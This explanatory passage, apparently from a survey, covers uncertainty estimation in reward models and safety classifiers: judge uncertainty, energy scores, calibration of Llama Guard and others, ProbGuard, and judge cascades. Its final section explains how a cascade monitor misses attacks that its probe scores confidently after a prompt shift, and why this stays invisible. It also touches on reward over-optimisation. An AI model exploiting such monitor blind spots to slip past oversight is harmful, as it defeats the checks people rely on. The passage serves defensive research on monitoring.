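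A Bradley-Terry reward model's confidence depends only on the gap between two rewards. A small gap may mean that the two answers are about equally good, or that the model was trained on too few such answers to tell them apart. A stronger judge is more likely to help in the second case. The gap can also be large when both answers are very unlike the training data, which makes the model look certain.

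Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate unfamiliarity separately in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They point out that disagreement among ordinary reward models is ambiguous, because the models may differ only in the constant each adds to all its scores for a prompt. Their judge avoids these constants by reading both responses at once and predicting the difference in reward directly.

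The judge converts each pair into a feature vector $\phi$. After training, the researchers compute a matrix $\Sigma$ from the training pairs, and define the uncertainty of a new pair as

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i s_i(1-s_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where $s_i$ is the judge's predicted probability for training pair $i$, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose both constants are 1 and there are two features. The training data contain 100 pairs with only the first feature and one pair with only the second, all with a predicted probability of one half. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ are then 26 and 1.25. A new pair with the common feature has an uncertainty of 1.02, and one with the rare feature has 1.34.

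On two benchmarks whose prompts and responses both differ from the training data, uncertainty was higher than on familiar pairs, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. This is evidence about the two shifts combined. An unfamiliar pair can still get a low uncertainty score if the network gives it the same features as familiar ones.

Another method detects unfamiliar responses token by token. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in its training responses. A response is called unsupported if it contains a token that this output rules out. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons with supported responses and 58.1% with unsupported ones.

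Unsupported responses became more common later in training, so stronger optimisation, rather than unfamiliar wording, may explain part of the gap. The researchers' training method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, which steers the policy away from them but also discourages new kinds of good answers. The test covers only response shift. On a new subject, the next-token prediction is itself a guess outside the training data.

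### Does the energy score survive the free constant?

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two rewards alone. They adapted the *energy score* from image classification:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

A higher score should mean a less familiar pair. The table shows how well the score separated the original English texts and summaries from translated ones. The false positive rate is measured at the threshold that gives a true positive rate of 95%.

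| What changed | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Texts only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The score separates the groups better than chance, but a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly misclassifies 60% to 72% of the other, which is too many errors for automatic decisions. Detection improved as the researchers scrambled the text more heavily, but it was weak on lightly scrambled summaries, where developers would need it most because the reward model was most overconfident there.

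The free constant removes the energy score's theoretical basis, because adding $C$ to both rewards changes the score by $-C$ without affecting the training loss. In the earlier fixed-threshold example, the pairs on cooking, law and medicine differ only in their constants, yet their energy scores are −2.0, 2.0 and −6.0. The medical pair would look more familiar than the cooking pair even if the reward model had never seen a medical question.

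The score can still be useful in practice. LeVine and colleagues found that it detected scrambled text better than the model's confidence did. Confidence depends only on the gap between the rewards, so their general level must carry some information about familiarity. Pairwise training doesn't guarantee that this will hold in another reward model.

The problem is worse for prompt shift because the constants can change with the prompts and move the score in either direction. This may partly explain the lower AUROC for translated texts. When only the responses change, the old and new pairs have the same prompts and so the same constants, which add noise but don't favour either group.

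Subtracting the reward of a reference answer, as Wang and colleagues do, would remove the constant. That might make new responses easier to detect, but it would also remove any real signal about new prompts. LeVine and colleagues didn't test this correction.

### Calibrated safety scores

Safety classifiers usually express uncertainty as a probability of harm, but these probabilities are often too extreme. *Temperature scaling* moves them toward 50% by dividing the classifier's logits by a constant $T$ above 1. With $T = 2$, a probability of 95% becomes 81%. The scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or the verdicts at a threshold of 50%.

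Liu and colleagues chose $T$ on one small data set and applied it to others. For Llama Guard, the average ECE fell from 28.5% to 26.3% on prompts and from 22.7% to 19.4% on responses. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, its ECE on prompts fell only from 68.1% to 66.7%, because a single $T$ can't correct errors that differ so much between data sets.

They also tried *contextual calibration*, which measures a classifier's bias on a blank input and divides it out. This needs no labelled data and lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six classifiers. But it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%, and on responses it raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 33.3%. The prompt results reflect prompt shift alone because classifying a prompt doesn't involve a response. The response data sets differed in both prompts and responses.

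*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a newer classifier, estimates the risk of a response that an author model has only begun to write. To produce each training target, the author model finishes the same first few tokens 16 times, and the target is the share of unsafe endings, so 8 unsafe endings give a target of 50%. The classifier's input includes the author model's probabilities for 50 possible tokens at each step, converted into a form that doesn't depend on that model's vocabulary.

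After ten tokens from Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.5% on one data set, compared with 9.8% for the best of 13 other methods. The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained on the same kind of target that the test used, while most of the other classifiers were trained to judge the text they are given, not to forecast how it would continue. The researchers also used a model they had trained themselves to decide which endings were unsafe.

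ProbGuard stayed well calibrated under response shift. After training on Qwen3-8B's responses, it had an ECE of 2.8% on a Llama model's responses and 0.7% on a Gemma model's. A version that used only the chosen tokens had an ECE of 1.8% on Qwen, 4.1% on Llama and 0.6% on Gemma, so the extra probabilities helped on Llama but not on the others. Several other methods also had their lowest errors on Gemma, which suggests that its responses were easier to score.

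For new prompts, the evidence comes from jailbreak tests rather than calibration scores. With ProbGuard stopping suspicious responses after ten tokens, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 0.75% of the time on average, compared with 2.4% with Llama Guard 3. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often ProbGuard would interrupt harmless answers.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

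A *cascade* runs a cheap judge on every case and a more expensive one only where the cheap judge is uncertain. Xu and colleagues sent the pairs with the highest uncertainty to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and compared this with sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Share passed on | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
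| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 9.2% of the pairs to the stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, recovered 38% of the difference between the two judges. On RM-Bench, sending 10.7% recovered only 18%, because the weaker judge made many more mistakes there than such a small share could cover. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the saving in time was smaller than the saving in calls.

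Using the cascade to provide rewards brought smaller gains. A policy trained with the weaker judge alone won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, up from 24.5% before training. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to the stronger judge raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5%. All these tests changed the prompts and the responses together.

The cascade of Kramár and colleagues combines their cyber-misuse probe with a prompted Gemini model. It has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. For a probe score $s$, the decision is

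$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1, \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2, \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept those with the best trade-off between cost and error.

On the researchers' weighted test error, the selected probe alone scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.04%. A cascade that passed about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. If every case cost the same, passing on 8% would cost about one twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so the one-fiftieth figure must involve shorter prompts or different thresholds. The error bars are wide and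 most of them overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

As more cases were passed to Flash, the error fell and then rose again, so the probe was evidently better than Flash on some of the cases where the probe was confident. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more expensive model, did worse than Flash as the second stage at every level of cost.

A cascade can't correct the first judge's confident errors, because the stronger judge never receives those cases. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, the probe scores 5 below $\tau_1$, 20 between the thresholds and 75 above $\tau_2$, and that the language model misses a tenth of the attacks it receives. The cascade misses 7 attacks. After a prompt shift, the probe scores 70 below $\tau_1$, 20 between the thresholds and 10 above $\tau_2$. The cascade now misses 72, and even a perfect language model would reduce that only to 70.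 The share of attacks sent to the language model is still 20%, so monitoring that share would not reveal the failure.

Long prompts could cause this failure in a probe that averages over all its tokens, because averaging can dilute an attack until it scores like harmless text. Kramár and colleagues reduced this risk by changing the probe, not by adding the language model. Xu and colleagues' results on safety pairs may show a milder case. Passing the most uncertain 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to a stronger judge raised accuracy on the safety category from 89.4% to 90.0%, while passing on random pairs raised it to 91.6%. Differences this small could be chance.

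Developers can look for confident errors by also sending a random sample of confident cases to the stronger judge. This works for common errors, but a small sample contains hardly any attacks. Developers who worry about rare attacks also need to insert known attacks of new kinds and count how many score below $\tau_1$.

The Gemini experiments cover only prompt shift. Replacing the monitored model would require a new probe, or at least new thresholds. In cascades that judge responses, a new author model can also weaken the second stage. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over a small judge shrank as the author models improved, so handing uncertain cases to a stronger judge may help least with the strongest author models.
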